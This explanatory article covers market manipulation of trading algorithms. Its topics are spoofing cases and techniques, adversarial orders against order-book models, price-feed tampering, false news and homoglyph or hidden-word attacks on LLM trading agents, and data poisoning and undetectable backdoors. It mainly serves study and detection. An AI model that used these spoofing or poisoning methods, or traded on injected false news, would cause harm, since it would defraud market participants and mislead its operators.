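A limit order is an offer to buy at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above one. It stays in the limit order book until someone fills it or the trader cancels it. The highest buy price in the book is the best bid, and the lowest sell price is the best offer. The mid-price is halfway between them.

The table shows an invented order book before and after one trader adds two orders.

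| Price | Side | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | Sell | 500 | 3,500 |
| $10.02 | Sell | 600 | 600 |
| $10.01 | Sell | 400 | 400 |
| $10.00 | Buy | 400 | 500 |
| $9.99 | Buy | 600 | 600 |
| $9.98 | Buy | 500 | 500 |

A simple way to summarise the book is the imbalance between the shares that people want to buy, B, and those they want to sell, S:

imbalance = (B − S) / (B + S)

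A model can learn from past data how often the price rose or fell after each level of imbalance. More complex models feed a long series of recent order books into a neural network. *UQ-LOB* (2026), for example, forecasts the mid-price and estimates how uncertain the forecast is.

At first, both sides of the book have 1,500 shares, so the imbalance is zero. The trader places a genuine order to buy 100 shares at $10.00 instead of paying $10.01. The trader also offers 3,000 shares at $10.03 with no intention of selling them. The imbalance drops to (1,600 − 4,500) / 6,100, or −0.48. A model that has learned to predict a price fall after such an imbalance may sell at $10.00. If enough sellers do this, they fill the genuine order, and the trader cancels the false one.

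The false order is fairly unlikely to be filled, because buyers would have to take the 1,500 shares ahead of it first. But the trader has saved only a cent a share, or $1 in total. Spoofing pays only if the trader repeats it many times or trades in much larger amounts.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 explicitly banned spoofing in US futures markets. Cancelling an order remains legal, and traders often do it because a client changes plans or news breaks. An order is a spoof if the trader already intended to cancel it when placing it, and the order book doesn't show that intention.

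### The Sarao and JPMorgan cases

Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, admitted in his *Plea Agreement* (2016) with the US Department of Justice that he made at least $12.9 million from spoofing between 2009 and 2014. Sarao traded E-mini futures, contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of US shares. One program placed a block of sell orders, usually five, with the nearest typically at least two price steps above the best offer. When the best offer moved, the program moved the whole block by the same amount, usually within half a second. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to fill them.

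Sarao activated this program 3,653 times, and it placed 19,888 orders. On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash" in US share prices, its orders made up on average more than 20% of the sell side of the order book while it was active. The agreement's account of that day does not attribute the crash to these orders.

A second program protected orders closer to the best price from being filled. Exchanges usually fill orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis. Whenever another trader joined the queue behind Sarao's order, the program added one contract to it, which sent it to the back. Sarao also placed 802 orders by hand for 2,000 contracts each, the largest size the exchange allowed, and cancelled most of them within two seconds.

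The JPMorgan case was much larger. According to the Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*, the bank's traders spoofed precious metals futures tens of thousands of times between 2008 and 2016, and US Treasury products thousands of times over almost the same period. Fortune (2020) reported that 15 traders had caused others in these markets to lose more than $300 million. The $920 million payment included $311.7 million in restitution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). If there were 50,000 episodes, the restitution would average about $6,200 per episode, possibly divided among several victims.

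### Recent cases

In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three former JPMorgan metals traders. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds convictions of former precious metal traders* (2025), the court ruled that spoofing is a scheme to defraud because it makes market participants believe that false orders reflect real supply and demand.

In newer cases, spoofers have separated their false orders from their genuine ones. In June 2026, the fund manager Mingran Wang pleaded guilty over a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the government alleged that Wang placed false orders through one brokerage and genuine orders through another, which helped hide that one person controlled both. Wang allegedly chose more than 150 thinly traded securities, where even a small order is a large part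 of the order book. The scheme made about $1.3 million, or a little over $400 per instance.

Sidney Lebental, a New York trader, paid $200,000 in May 2026 to settle Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) allegations of placing false orders on some 50 occasions in 2019. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), Lebental allegedly placed the false orders mainly in one Treasury futures contract and made the real trades in related futures and Treasury securities. Someone watching only that contract would have seen cancelled orders but no matching profit. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reports that Lebental neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

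These cases are a poor guide to how common spoofing is. The Lebental settlement came almost seven years after the trades. Regulators can also drop a case, as the CFTC did in December 2025 with one against an energy trading firm, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025).

### Whether the victims were learned models

The Sarao and JPMorgan documents describe the victims as "other market participants". That could mean people watching a screen, programs following fixed rules, or learned models.

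The best evidence that spoofers fooled software comes from the case of James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, precious metals traders at Deutsche Bank. In an electronic chat, Chanu applauded another trader for tricking "the algorithm", according to the appeals court's ruling, which is reprinted in a U.S. Supreme Court *Appendix* (2022). The ruling does not describe the algorithm, which may have followed a rule that a programmer wrote by hand, such as selling whenever sell orders outnumber buy orders two to one.

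Any model that read the same order books at the time would have received the false orders along with the real ones. To show that the false orders caused a loss, the model's owner would have to compare its actual trades with those it would have made without them. None of these legal documents contains such a comparison.

### Adding orders to recorded order books

Researchers can make this comparison with their own models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They used the first hour of each trading day, with 16 days for training and four for testing.

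Their models did not use the imbalance. They used the average price of all the shares in the ten best buy and ten best sell levels:

average = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price at level i and sᵢ is the number of shares there. Each model received a minute of these averages, one every hundredth of a second, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models did slightly better, which can be enough to make money in this kind of trading.

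In the first attack, the researchers had a budget of $100,000 and used each model's own calculations to find orders that would make it give wrong answers. For comparison, they added random orders worth more than $2 million. The table shows the results for two of the stocks.

| Stock | Model | Ordinary accuracy | With random orders | With chosen orders | Average value of chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
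| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford | Simple neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford | Recurrent neural network | 36.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Simple neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | Recurrent neural network | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

For Ford, the chosen orders made up 0.4% or less of the shares in the order book. Nvidia's shares cost about 20 times as much and traded less often, so the attacker could change the average only in coarse steps.

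Goldblum and colleagues call this first attack entirely unrealistic because the attacker knew the model, the correct prediction and the whole minute of data, including what other traders were about to do. The result shows how fragile the models were, but nobody could carry out the attack in a live market.

In a second attack, the researchers calculated one sequence of orders in advance to produce a particular prediction, such as a fall, and added it to many later recordings of Ford's order book. Orders calculated for the simple neural network fooled it 36% of the time, though they made up only 0.8% of the shares in the book. The same orders fooled the recurrent network 40% of the time and the linear model 12%, so an attacker could have some success without knowing the victim's model.

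These rates cover only cases where the model had been right and the correct answer differed from the one the attacker wanted. The models were right little more than a third of the time, so the rates give little indication of how much money a trader would lose. Like other kinds of evasion, the attacks don't change the model's accuracy on undisturbed data, so backtesting would not reveal the weakness unless the past market data contained similar orders. The researchers suggest using their attacks as an additional test before a model goes into use.

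### Changing the price feed

A second experiment, in *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020), assumed an attacker who could alter the data on its way to the trader. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, someone who hacked the broker or someone who intercepted the connection. This is not spoofing, because the attacker would not need to place an order.

The researchers used minute-by-minute prices of S&P 500 shares from September 2017 to February 2018. They trained three neural networks to predict from 25 minutes of data whether a share's price would rise or fall in the next five. The networks were right 65.6% to 68.3% of the time on test data. The researchers then used data from three days in early January to calculate a pattern of small price changes, which they added to data from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share's price,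 or less than four cents for a group of shares that cost $141 on average.

With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. That figure overstates the effect, because half the test cases were real rises and the networks would have predicted many of them anyway. The proportion of predictions that changed is a better measure. In a test on 15 shares, the pattern changed 40% to 44% of predictions, while random alterations of the same size changed 16% to 18%. A network that almost always predicts a rise is right about half the time on these cases, so the attack removed most or all of its advantage over guessing.

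A pattern calculated for one network worked about as well on the others, with success rates between 93% and 95% for IBM and Apple shares. But the data for all three networks was prepared in the same way, which probably helped the pattern transfer. A competitor's model that uses different features might be harder to fool.

Nehemya and colleagues also tested defences, giving the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing the exact pattern. One detector failed to find the altered data and another raised too many false alarms. Retraining a network with 40% altered examples reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but also lowered its accuracy on ordinary data from almost 70% to just under 60%.

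Comparing prices from several brokers is a simpler defence, since an attacker would have to alter all the feeds in the same way. It costs money, and unaltered feeds can also differ because of errors or delays. It would not help against spoofing, because a false order is in the order book and every unaltered feed will include it.

### Markets that respond

Both experiments used recorded trading, so the other traders could not react. Traders in simulated markets can react, but they are much simpler than real traders.

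*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulation with 1,000 ordinary traders, ten traders that predicted prices from the order book's imbalance, and a spoofer. Over 1,160 simulated days, spoofing was profitable and harmed the traders that used the imbalance. Larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit. Their distance from the best price made no difference within the tested range of three to eight levels.

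The attacker did much worse in *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021). Miot trained a simple classifier on a simulated order book and used it to choose orders meant to mislead a market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell. This market maker followed a fixed rule based on the imbalance. Its median profit fell to 92% of the normal level, only slightly below the 95% it earned when another trader placed random orders. The attacker lost about 50,000 units of the simulation's money on average, while the market maker's normal mean profit was 177,000.

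*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how a hypothetical order would change the expected price move, depending on the order's size and its distance from the best price. A market supervisor could use these estimates to find when and in which markets a false order would be most profitable.

### What a real attacker would lack

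A false order can have the opposite effect to the one intended, because the attacker would usually not know which features the victim's model uses. In the invented order book, the false sell order made the imbalance strongly negative, which suggests a fall. But it also raised the average price used by Goldblum and colleagues from $10.005 to $10.017, because sell orders have higher prices than buy orders. A model that expects recent movements to continue would predict a rise from that increase. To make their models predict a fall, the researchers had to place sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders.

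Speed is another obstacle. Nehemya and colleagues argue that the attack by Goldblum's team would work only on thinly traded shares, because in a busy market the order book could change completely before the attacker's orders arrived. Goldblum's team, however, had more difficulty with Nvidia, the stock that traded less. The two findings concern different problems, because Goldblum's team used recorded market data, which can show how far an order moves the average but not whether it would arrive in time. Wang's choice of thinly traded securities suggests that real spoofers find quiet markets easier.

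An attacker also can't stop other people from accepting a false order. Suppose good news arrives while the false offer of 3,000 shares at $10.03 is in the book. Buyers take all the shares, and the price rises to $10.20. The attacker must supply shares worth 17 cents more each than the buyers paid, a loss of $510 on a scheme meant to save $1. Goldblum's team calculated that an attack cost less than $1 on average, but only because prices in their data rose about as often as they fell. A single attack can still lose far more than that.

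Skilled spoofers can reduce the risk of their false orders being filled, as Sarao did with his programs. He nearly always cancelled the 2,000-contract orders in time. Someone using a model-based attack would have less freedom to do this, because the orders that best mislead the model may be at prices that other traders are likely to accept.

### Ten years of losses

A trading firm constantly measures its profit and loss, but this is a weak way to detect manipulation. Suppose false orders cost a strategy 0.02% of its value a day, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.5%. After n days, the standard error of the average return is

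0.5% / √n

The loss reaches two standard errors when 0.02% = 2 × 0.5% / √n, which gives n = 2,500 trading days, or about ten years. By then, the manipulation would have cost a $100 million fund about $50 million.

Even this estimate is optimistic. Chance could make the measured loss larger or smaller than the true one, so after ten years it would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows what it would have earned without the manipulation. If the firm estimated this from an earlier period of the same length, each period would have to last 5,000 days. Few strategies stay unchanged for that long, and a gradual fall in profit could instead mean that competitors had learned the same patterns.

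Prediction accuracy provides more data than daily profit. Suppose the simple neural network for Ford makes 360 predictions a day, and an attacker disturbs 1% of them, cutting accuracy on those from 36.6% to 7.2%. Overall accuracy drops by 0.29 percentage points. If the predictions are independent, the drop reaches two standard errors after about 108,000 predictions. That takes 300 trading days, which is more than a year but much less than ten years.

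### Looking at the right trades

A firm can detect the loss sooner if it can separate the affected trades from the rest. Suppose the $100 million fund makes 1,000 independent trades a day, and the manipulation costs it $1,000 on each of 20 trades. The daily loss is $20,000, the same 0.02% as before. A daily standard deviation of $500,000 implies a standard deviation of about $15,800 per trade. If the firm looks only at the affected trades, the average loss of $1,000 reaches two standard errors after 1,000 trades, which takes 50 days, 98% less time than if it looked at all its trades.

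The firm could look for these trades in a detailed market feed, which shows when each order enters and leaves the book. For example, it could select every trade made shortly after a large order appeared and shortly before it disappeared. It would have to choose this rule before seeing the results, because selecting only losing trades would always show a loss. It would also need a comparison group, since honest traders cancel large orders when news arrives, and the same news can cause the firm's losses.

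Breaking down losses by counterparty could be even more useful. If one trader repeatedly profits from trading with the model just before cancelling orders on the opposite side, the pattern might be clear after a few dozen trades. But in an anonymous market, the firm often can't see who it traded with. The exchange and the regulator can, so they are better placed to make this check.

### What order records show

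Exchanges also have a more direct measure, the share of a trader's orders that end in a trade. Suppose traders in a market normally fill 10% of their large orders. If fills are independent, a trader who places 100 such orders has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of filling none. A hundred orders can therefore provide stronger evidence than ten years of a victim's profits.

Honest traders differ a lot in how often they cancel orders, so the most convincing comparisons are within one person's trading. Vorley and Chanu sometimes used iceberg orders, which display only a small part of their full size. Close to 90% of the volume in these orders traded, compared with only 0.2% in their fully visible ones. A spoofer needs other people to see a large order, while a trader who wants to trade has reason to hide it, because showing it can move the price the wrong way.

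Only 0.57% of large orders from Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing, stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders, according to the law firm Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017). LexBlog reports that he filled 0.08% of his large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and accounted for 96% of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on another exchange.

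A rule that flagged orders lasting less than a second would have caught Coscia but missed some of Sarao's spoofing. At about 9:34 a.m. on 10 March 2014, Sarao placed five sell orders with a combined face value of $140 million. They stayed four to eight price levels from the best offer until he cancelled them at about 11:00. The low share of filled orders would have been a better clue than their duration.

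Spoofers can also try to avoid such measures. Notes from Wang's computer allegedly included advice to randomise the pattern, rotate between securities and spoof less often, even if that reduced profit. An exchange that examined each brokerage account separately would have seen one account cancelling its orders and others having theirs filled. Investigators have to combine records from several accounts or markets to detect schemes like Wang's or the one alleged against Lebental.

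Some researchers are training classifiers to detect false orders. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) looks for those that a spoofer has spread over several price levels within milliseconds. Reliable training labels are scarce, because the order book doesn't record traders' intentions and courts have examined relatively few cases. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) therefore uses weak supervision, or training on approximate labels. A detector trained this way may learn to find only the forms of spoofing that the labelling rules describe.

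A correct alarm about a spoofer doesn't show whether the false orders changed a particular model's predictions. A firm can test this by removing the suspicious orders from its recorded data, running the model again and counting the predictions that change. The result would be approximate, because other traders may also have reacted to the false orders, and the firm can't remove their reactions from the data.

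## False news and company reports written for trading algorithms

Many trading systems read news, company reports and social media posts, so outsiders can influence them just by writing, without the brokerage account and money needed to place false orders. A single false message can move prices within minutes. Companies can also gradually change the wording of their reports, making a model that relies on certain words less accurate over several years.

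### Turning text into a number

The simplest method is to count words. A program compares a company's report with a list of negative words and calculates

negative tone = listed negative words / all words

Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a widely used list of negative words for financial text in 2011. General lists work badly in this field because they count words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative, though these are routine in company accounts. Suppose 600 of the 40,000 words in a report are on the list, which gives a negative tone of 1.5%. If the figure was 1.2% a year earlier, a fund's program might sell the shares before most people have opened the report.

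Some firms buy ready-made scores of news articles. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes how RavenPack, a data company, sent its subscribers scores for each article on the Dow Jones Newswire in about a third of a second. One score from 0 to 100 showed whether the news was good or bad for a company, and another showed how relevant it was. Share prices reacted to articles with a relevance of at least 90 and hardly at all to the rest.

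Language models can process whole sentences, so they need not treat "avoided a loss" as bad news. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives an example prompt for judging whether a headline is good or bad for a share, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) describes a commercial service that processes more than 250,000 news links a day. Its model discards unimportant articles and rates the others on five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

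### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. New York time, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. The main US share indexes fell about 1% within minutes, and the price of oil and the yield on US government bonds also dipped. Reuters estimated that the S&P 500 companies had lost $136.5 billion in value, according to the broadcaster KQED. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12 p.m., and share prices quickly recovered.

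It is less clear whether trading programs or people did the selling. The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* says shares plunged within seconds and blames software that monitors headlines. But a trader's blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, uses a chart of S&P 500 futures to put the start of the fall about two minutes after the tweet. A program that scores text in a third of a second would not need two minutes, but people would need time to see the message and pass it on. Von Beschwitz and colleagues note that some commentators quickly blamed trading programs, while others held human traders mainly responsible.

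Programs could also have made the fall worse without reading anything. In a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, a market participant complained that high-frequency traders cancel their orders "on even one little tweet". When buy orders disappear, the remaining sales push the price down further. A program that reacts only to sudden price changes would cancel its orders whether the news was true or false.

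Von Beschwitz and colleagues used RavenPack's mistakes to find much better evidence that programs trade on text. The company improved its software several times and recalculated the scores of old articles. The researchers could then find articles that had reached subscribers with a high relevance score but received a low one from the newer software. Prices moved after these articles too, then corrected after about 30 seconds. A 2018 version of *First to "Read" the News* describes the distortions as small.

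The researchers also compared important articles that RavenPack had scored correctly with important ones it had missed. When the score was correct, the share of the two-minute price reaction that occurred in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher, a difference of about a tenth of the average share. Articles from before RavenPack launched in April 2009 showed no such difference, so it probably came from the scores rather than the articles. These errors were accidental, but a deliberately misleading article that got the same scores could have a similar effect.

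### Company reports for machine readers

Companies know that programs read their reports. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports filed with the US securities regulator rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied whether companies write differently because programs read their reports.

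They used machine downloads, and share ownership by investors equipped with AI, to estimate how much of a company's readership consists of programs. Then they looked at what happened after Loughran and McDonald published their list, which told companies which words a program was likely to count as negative. The method, called difference-in-differences, can be written as

effect = (H_after − H_before) − (L_after − L_before)

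where H is the average negative tone at companies with many machine readers and L is the average at companies with few. Suppose H falls from 1.50% to 1.35% and L from 1.50% to 1.45%. The effect is −0.10 percentage points. An improving economy might explain a fall of 0.05 points at every company, but the subtraction removes it.

Cao and colleagues found that measured negativity fell more at companies with many machine readers. They found a similar change after 2018, when the language model BERT became available. Companies with many machine readers probably differ in other ways, such as size, so one such result could be a coincidence, but that is less likely when similar results follow two different events. Audio software also rated the voices of these companies' executives as more positive and excited.

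The study is good evidence that companies adapt their language to programs, but a lower count of negative words doesn't show that any trader lost money. It is debatable whether this is manipulation. A company that describes the same loss in words that are not on the list has told its human readers nothing false, and companies have always tried to make bad news sound better. But if the company chooses those words so that a program will rate the report more favourably than the facts justify, it is acting much like a spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter. Cao and colleagues mention manipulation and collusion as possible results of the trend.

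A reasonable test for a report worded with algorithms in mind is whether a careful human reader would still learn everything important from it. If the report includes all the losses and risks, rewording them is closer to ordinary presentation, and the weakness is in a trading signal that depends on particular words. A report containing text that only programs could see would be much harder to defend.

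### One altered headline in fourteen months

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested what hidden changes to headlines would cost a trading system. Their system traded ten large US shares in a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. It combined two signals for each share:

score = w_p × (predicted price change) + w_n × (average news sentiment)

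The weights w_p and w_n add up to 1. A neural network predicted the price change from past prices, and FinBERT, a language model for financial text, rated the headlines. The system averaged the sentiment over seven days and bought or sold when the score was far enough from zero. Without an attack, it earned 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

The simulated attacker could alter the headlines about one company on one day. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, and the system failed to match 99.1% of the altered headlines to the right company. The other attack added negative words that a human reader would not see, and the system's rating of 65.6% of the headlines changed from positive to negative or the reverse. The researchers repeated both attacks for every company and every day with news.

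Replacing letters reduced the 14-month return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and adding hidden words reduced it by 3.18. Both did the most damage on 28 February 2024, when altering headlines about Tesla reduced the return by 17.7 points. But altering Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the return by 4.58 points.

One day's headlines reduced profit by almost a fifth on average, which is surprisingly large. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one wrong decision changes how much money is available for later trades, so it can affect the rest of the simulation. The result is therefore sensitive to small changes of any kind. If the undisturbed run happened to be lucky, even harmless random changes would tend to lower its return. Testing such changes would show how much of the 3.67 points came from misleading the model.

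The system's owner would probably not have noticed the average loss, because a return of 15.55% still looks good and the owner would not know that it could have been 19.22%. Counting the headlines that the system recognised for each company would have been a better way to spot the problem. In an example from 1 August 2024, the system connected eight of nine original headlines with Nvidia, but none after the letters had changed. A day without any recognised news about one of the world's most closely followed companies should look strange.

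The researchers repeated the tests with other language models in place of FinBERT. The table compares FinBERT with three of these models when the attacker replaced letters. The average change is the average size of the change in return, whether the return rose or fell.

| Model | Return without attack | Average change | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.46 points | 17.7 points |
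| FinGPT | 17.0% | 4.0 points | 16.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 points | 7.0 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

OpenAI's o3 resisted the attack best because it often recognised the foreign letters, but it earned 2.4 points less than FinBERT when nobody attacked. Since the attack cost FinBERT 3.67 points on average, switching to o3 would pay off only if the owner expected at least a two-in-three chance of such an attack during the 14 months. Converting the letters back is a better defence. The researchers' program for this always stopped the attack and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, though it would miss lookalike characters not on its list.

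### Invented news and the agents that trade on it

Cleaning up characters doesn't help against a false story written in ordinary text. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested such stories on a trading agent, a program that lets a language model decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Some US brokers already let customers connect agents like this to their accounts. The simulated attacker could only post text where the agent looked for news.

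The researchers tested an agent based on the small model GPT-4o-mini on 15 US shares. False information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injection. Like the cover stories in malware, a false report doesn't require the model to depart from its instructions. Two short false reports about serious misconduct changed the decision for all 15 shares in every run. When the researchers removed signs of credibility from one of these reports but kept its claim, it no longer changed the decision, so the model seems to have responded more to style than to evidence.

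Random variation does not explain these results, because the decision never changed in 150 runs without an attack. In most tests, the researchers labelled the false item as adversarial. Without that label, a selection of the strongest stories changed between 46% and 72% of decisions by four models from three companies. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had not changed any decision in response to a labelled story, but it changed 46% without the label, so a developer who tested only with labelled attacks would have thought it was immune.

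Larger models were only somewhat more resistant. On five strong attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%. Adding up to 240 general market headlines to the agent's news did not weaken the attack. Real reports that contradicted the false story might have helped, but Wang and Saxena did not test that.

The effect on profits was much less clear. The researchers simulated two months of trading in six shares, with $10,000 in the account and another $10,000 available to borrow. A single false story changed the final balance by an average of only $30 or $125, depending on whether the story was good or bad. Repeated good stories made the agent buy more, and because the market happened to rise, the account ended with $1,309 more on average. Repeated bad stories cost it $309.

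The repeated good stories increased the manipulated agent's risk, but an owner who looked only at profit might conclude that it was doing well. The account's largest fall from its peak was 7.9 percentage points worse on average, and each story led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. Unusually large trades after a single news item would have been a better warning than the final balance.

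*TradeTrap* (2025) reports a similar problem with an agent that followed a fixed procedure. The procedure kept returns fairly stable when researchers fed the agent false news and altered data, but it did not make the model any better at recognising false stories, which still influenced the agent's decisions.

A false story can enter a trading agent's reasoning without changing the trade, so it helps to measure the two separately. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that in the AutoRedTrader experiment 69% of false items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. The survey also found that studies of manipulated inputs do not record which inputs each decision used and where they came from. With such a record, a firm could rerun the model without a false story, just as it can without suspicious orders.

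### False reports in 2026

On 1 September 2026, a false report lifted the shares of Chinese makers of optical modules, which carry data as light between computers. According to the report, the White House had asked the US communications regulator to exempt these products from import restrictions for 12 months. Investors soon noticed that the regulator had not announced a general ban to exempt them from. The industry insider named as the source said that someone had impersonated him, and some of the shares lost part of their gains, according to *一篇“假作文”，引发的跳水* (2026), an article in the newspaper China Fund News (中国基金报). The article quotes a market participant who suspected that people with fast trading tools had profited, but offers no evidence that programs bought the shares because of the false report.

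Language models also make false reports easier to write. In May 2026, a man in Sichuan published an AI-written article of about 3,000 characters with invented claims about Chinese share-trading rules and taxes. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), the police said he wanted income from online traffic and gave him an administrative penalty. The article could have misled trading programs even if he didn't intend it to.

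Other writers publish false reports to move a company's share price. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a false report about Farmland Partners, a US company, published by people who had already bet that its shares would fall. Investigators can look for such bets even if they can't tell which traders, human or automated, acted on the report.

Wang and Saxena note that regulators already apply market manipulation rules to false social media posts. US lawmakers have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission how it will supervise AI trading agents. Rules against false statements are much harder to apply to a company that has only replaced some accurate words with other accurate ones.

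### How a text signal wears out

Everyone watching the market saw the fall of April 2013, and the Associated Press explained it five minutes after the tweet. But when a fund's text signal slowly becomes less accurate, no one tells the fund why. Trading signals often lose value as competitors discover them, so the fund may attribute the decline to competition and replace the model.

Suppose a fund ranks 3,000 companies by the tone of their reports, and the correlation between tone and later returns is 0.05. That is weak, but it may be enough to make money across so many shares. If every company removed a tenth of its negative words, the ranking would stay the same and the fund would lose nothing. But Cao and colleagues found that companies with more to gain adapted their reports more, and uneven changes disturb the ranking.

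If these changes add random variation with half the variance of the original tone, the correlation drops to

0.05 × √(1 / 1.5) ≈ 0.041

The signal has lost nearly a fifth of its strength. To detect this from returns, the fund would compare the correlation before and after the change. With n independent reports in each period, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/n), so the drop reaches two standard errors when n is about 95,000. The fund would need almost eight years of reports before the change and almost eight years after it. Detection would take longer still because share prices tend to move together, which makes the reports less independent.

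Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that traders relied more on RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had recently been accurate. A model that gives less weight to a signal as it becomes less accurate will lose less money, but it also makes the problem less visible, because the fund can reduce its losses without finding out why the signal got worse.

The effect can be detected much sooner in the reports' wording than in returns. In the earlier example, negative tone fell by 0.10 percentage points more at companies with many machine readers than at those with few. Suppose each group has 1,000 companies, and tone varies between companies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one annual report per company before the change and one after, the standard error of this difference is at most about 0.03 points if a company's two reports tend to be similar. The difference is then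 more than three standard errors after a single year.

This comparison would show that companies had adapted, but not whether the signal had become misleading. To find out, the fund could have analysts rate a sample of the reports and check whether the program now rates them more favourably than the analysts do. It could also switch to a private word list, which would be harder for companies to write for. Replacing the list with a public language model might help less, since companies adapted to BERT too.

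## Gradual poisoning and backdoors that testing cannot find

Companies that reword their reports a little each year can unintentionally weaken a fund's text signal. An attacker can deliberately do something similar to a model that its operator keeps retraining. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) simulated such an attack on a detector of abnormal network traffic in *ANTIDOTE*. When they increased the traffic on certain links by 5% a week, the share of attacks that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks.

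An operator with the right test could have measured that rise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no practical test of this kind exists for some backdoors.

### How the detector learns what is normal

The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities. It looks for denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a victim with floods of traffic. The researchers used data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. Each measurement lists the traffic on 54 links over five minutes. The measurements are unlabeled, so the detector treats the usual pattern as normal and flags whatever doesn't fit it.

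It finds the pattern by principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction in which the measurements vary most:

v₁ = the vector w of length 1 that maximises ‖Yw‖

where each row of Y is one measurement minus the average. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. In Abilene, four components captured most of the variation. The detector works out how much of each new measurement these four can reproduce, and raises an alarm if the remainder, r, is too large:

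‖r‖² > Q

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, whose traffic normally rises and falls by equal amounts. The first component points equally along both. A flood that adds 60 units to B alone lies 60/√2, or about 42 units, away from that direction, so a detector with a threshold of 30 raises an alarm. But an attacker could first add traffic to B at busy times, until B rises by two units whenever A rises by one. After retraining, the component tilts towards B, and the same flood lies only 60/√5, or about 27 units, away, so the detector raises no alarm.

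### A few per cent more each week

In the experiment, the attacker plans to flood one route through the network and prepares by sending extra traffic, or "chaff", along it. The most realistic attacker knows only the current traffic on the link where the chaff enters, and adds more chaff the further that traffic is above average.

One week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of attacks missed from 3.67% to 28%. An attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link, which is impossible in practice, could raise it to 38%. Because a sudden jump in traffic might give the attacker away, the researchers also tried spreading the chaff over many weeks. They called this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about boiling a frog by heating the water slowly.

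The operator in the simulation retrains the detector every week on the previous week's measurements, leaving out any that the current detector flagged. This removes crude poison. But if the chaff is small compared with the previous week's traffic, most of it stays in the training data and tilts the components slightly, so more chaff can go undetected the next week.

The table shows the results for four growth rates, as reported in Nelson's dissertation. The last column is for ANTIDOTE, the researchers' more robust detector.

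| Weekly growth in traffic on the attacked links | Attacks missed by the PCA detector | Attacks missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks after a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peaks after a few weeks, then falls |

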